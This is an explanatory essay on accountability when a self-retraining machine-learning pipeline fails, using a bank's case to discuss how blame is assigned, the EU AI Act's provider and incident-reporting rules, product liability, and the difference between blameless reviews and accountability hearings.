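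Another danger is blaming the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. These operators absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which operators and pilots received much of the criticism.

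The on-call engineer at the bank had no reason to use the veto. She was asleep, no alert woke her, and the candidate model had passed every test, so she would have seen nothing wrong if she had looked. But she was the only person named in the entry who was on duty that night, and "did not use the veto" would make her look negligent if the entry didn't also record that the pipeline sent no alert. A log that lists what people failed to do should always include what they could see and do at the time.

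An operator can be partly to blame for a failure without deserving most of the blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis to charge the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

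### Four candidates for responsibility

| Who answers | Reason to choose them | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline owner | Proposed the promotion test and could have asked for separate test data | May have lacked the money or staff to fix a known weakness |
| Senior executive | Controls the budget and accepted the bank's total loss | Probably never heard of the test files |
| The bank | Profits from the pipeline and can compensate customers | A penalty on the whole firm may not change anyone's behaviour |
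| Supplier of the feed | Changed the units | The bank chose to trust the files, and its customers have no contract with the supplier |

Much of the disagreement goes away once the bank treats compensation, explanation and fault separately. The bank should compensate the refused customers at once, because they dealt only with the bank and shouldn't have to wait while it argues with its supplier. The pipeline owner should explain what happened, whether or not the owner made a mistake, because the bank's table of responsibilities assigns the promotion test to that role.

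Whether anyone deserves a penalty depends on the earlier records. If the owner knew that the test shared a feed with the training data and did nothing, the owner is at fault. If the owner asked for a separate source and the executive refused to pay for it, the executive is mostly at fault. If nobody had thought of the hazard, the independent reviewers should explain why they missed it when they approved the range. The bank should therefore record every known weakness it accepts and who accepted it.

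The case against the supplier also needs evidence. *SoK*, a 2021 survey of machine learning governance by Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, argues that accountability first requires ownership claims, for both models and training data, that nobody can forge or deny. It also distinguishes a model's owner from its builder and the collector of its data, who may belong to different companies. The bank could require the supplier to sign every file and state its units in the contract. The supplier then couldn't deny having sent the amounts in cents, and the bank could try to recover its $12,000.

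### When a buyer becomes the provider

The AI Act places most duties on the provider of a high-risk system, which is usually the company that developed it. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways in which another company can become the provider:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
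- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The Act's exclusion for fraud detection covers the bank's fraud models only while that is their main intended purpose, as Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains. If the bank had bought those models and its marketing team used the scores to judge who deserves more credit, the bank could become the provider of a high-risk system even if nobody changed the code. If the bank had bought a credit-scoring model, a retraining pipeline that went beyond the planned changes could also make it the provider.

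The first provider then loses that status for that system. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that the system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A buyer should therefore check the contract for such a clause before putting a model to a new use.

Suppliers of models, tools and components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access the provider needs, though most free and open-source components are exempt. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on responsibilities between companies and on substantial modification.

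### Reporting serious incidents

Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives a provider at most 15 days to report after it or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

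Because the reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of an incident, a provider that monitors its system badly may learn of an incident late and still report it on time. Delays in getting labels have the same effect. The bank's rules should limit the time allowed to notice a failure as well as the time allowed to report it.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance by 2 August 2025, but a draft did not appear until 26 September, in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Under the draft, misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy can count as incidents or malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. They must still lead to one of the listed harms, so a refused petrol purchase would rarely qualify.

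artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty, but FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the requirements for uses such as credit scoring have moved to December 2027. It isn't obvious how much the duty covers between those dates.

A self-updating pipeline could easily break another rule in Article 73. A provider must investigate an incident, but until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Because the rule applies to investigations, it probably doesn't forbid a rollback that stops the harm. But a nightly pipeline alters the system without anyone deciding to. A provider should therefore have its pipeline copy the faulty model, its data and its settings before every rollback, and pause retraining until someone confirms the copy is complete.

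### Liability for products that keep learning

EU member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, from 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, and it treats software as a product. Under the directive, a person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within its control. A carmaker that retrains the model behind its automatic brakes every month therefore remains responsible for each new version. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control,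 and then supplies it, takes on a manufacturer's liability.

When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. The directive's introduction adds that a manufacturer whose design allows a product to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This is a practical answer to Matthias, because the injured person can be compensated even if nobody could have predicted what the machine learned. Nissenbaum had also recommended strict liability for some software. But compensation doesn't show who, if anyone, behaved badly. In many countries, the manufacturer can still argue that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover.

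The directive gives manufacturers a legal reason to keep good records. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A carmaker that can't find the test results for the model in a crashed car would start the case at a serious disadvantage.

The bank's customers would gain little from this law because it covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. A driver whose card the bank refuses would have to rely on her contract, consumer law or the bank's complaints procedure.

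### Learning from a failure without excusing it

Software companies often investigate failures with a blameless review, which Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes. Reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted reasonably on the information they had, and look for the conditions that allowed the failure. People who expect punishment hide details that the organisation needs.

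Amy Edmondson, in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), studied medication errors in eight hospital units. To her surprise, units with better leadership and teamwork had higher recorded error rates, apparently because their staff were more willing to report mistakes. Eight units are too few to prove this explanation, but the result is a reason not to reward a team for reporting few incidents.

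The objection is that a review without consequences isn't accountability in Bovens's sense. A bank could carefully review each of its 146 bad promotions and change nothing. Customers who were refused have good reason to want more than a review.

American aviation shows how to combine open reporting with accountability. Pilots can report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't use these reports to punish pilots, and it waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots can speak openly because the organisation that collects the reports isn't the one that punishes, and because they know the exceptions in advance.

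The bank could do something similar with two separate processes:

| | Incident review | Accountability hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How did the failure happen, and what would prevent another? | Did the people in charge do what their roles required? |
| Who leads it | An engineer from another team | The board's risk committee, with the independent reviewers as advisers |
| Who attends | Everyone involved, including the on-call engineer | The pipeline owner, and the senior executive if money or staffing was an issue |
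| Main evidence | The decision entries and people's own accounts | The decision entries, approvals, accepted weaknesses and overdue repairs |
| Result | Repairs, each with an owner and a deadline | Compensation, a suspended range, lower pay or a change of role |

If the independent reviewers' own approval is in question, the outside auditor should advise the committee instead.

The hearing doesn't use what people admitted in the review. It covers decisions people had time to think about, such as approving a test or postponing a repair, and not what a tired engineer did in the middle of the night. The bank should announce in advance that anyone who edits the log, deliberately bypasses the promotion test, or hides a failure loses the protection of the blameless review.

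After the petrol failure, the review might call for a nightly comparison of old payment files and a separate source of test data. The pipeline owner would then have to explain to the committee why the separate source wasn't already in place when the hazard was on the bank's list. If the same failure recurs after the repair deadline, the committee should suspend the pre-approved range, so that the pipeline can't promote anything until the owner has fixed the problem. This penalty falls on the people who can make the repair, and it also protects customers.

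The bank can't promise staff complete confidentiality in an incident review, and it should tell them so before they speak. A court or regulator may demand the review notes, and a serious incident report may have to include some of the same facts. The bank should also ask reviewers to record established facts separately from guesses, so that no one later mistakes an engineer's first theory for the bank's official account of the cause.
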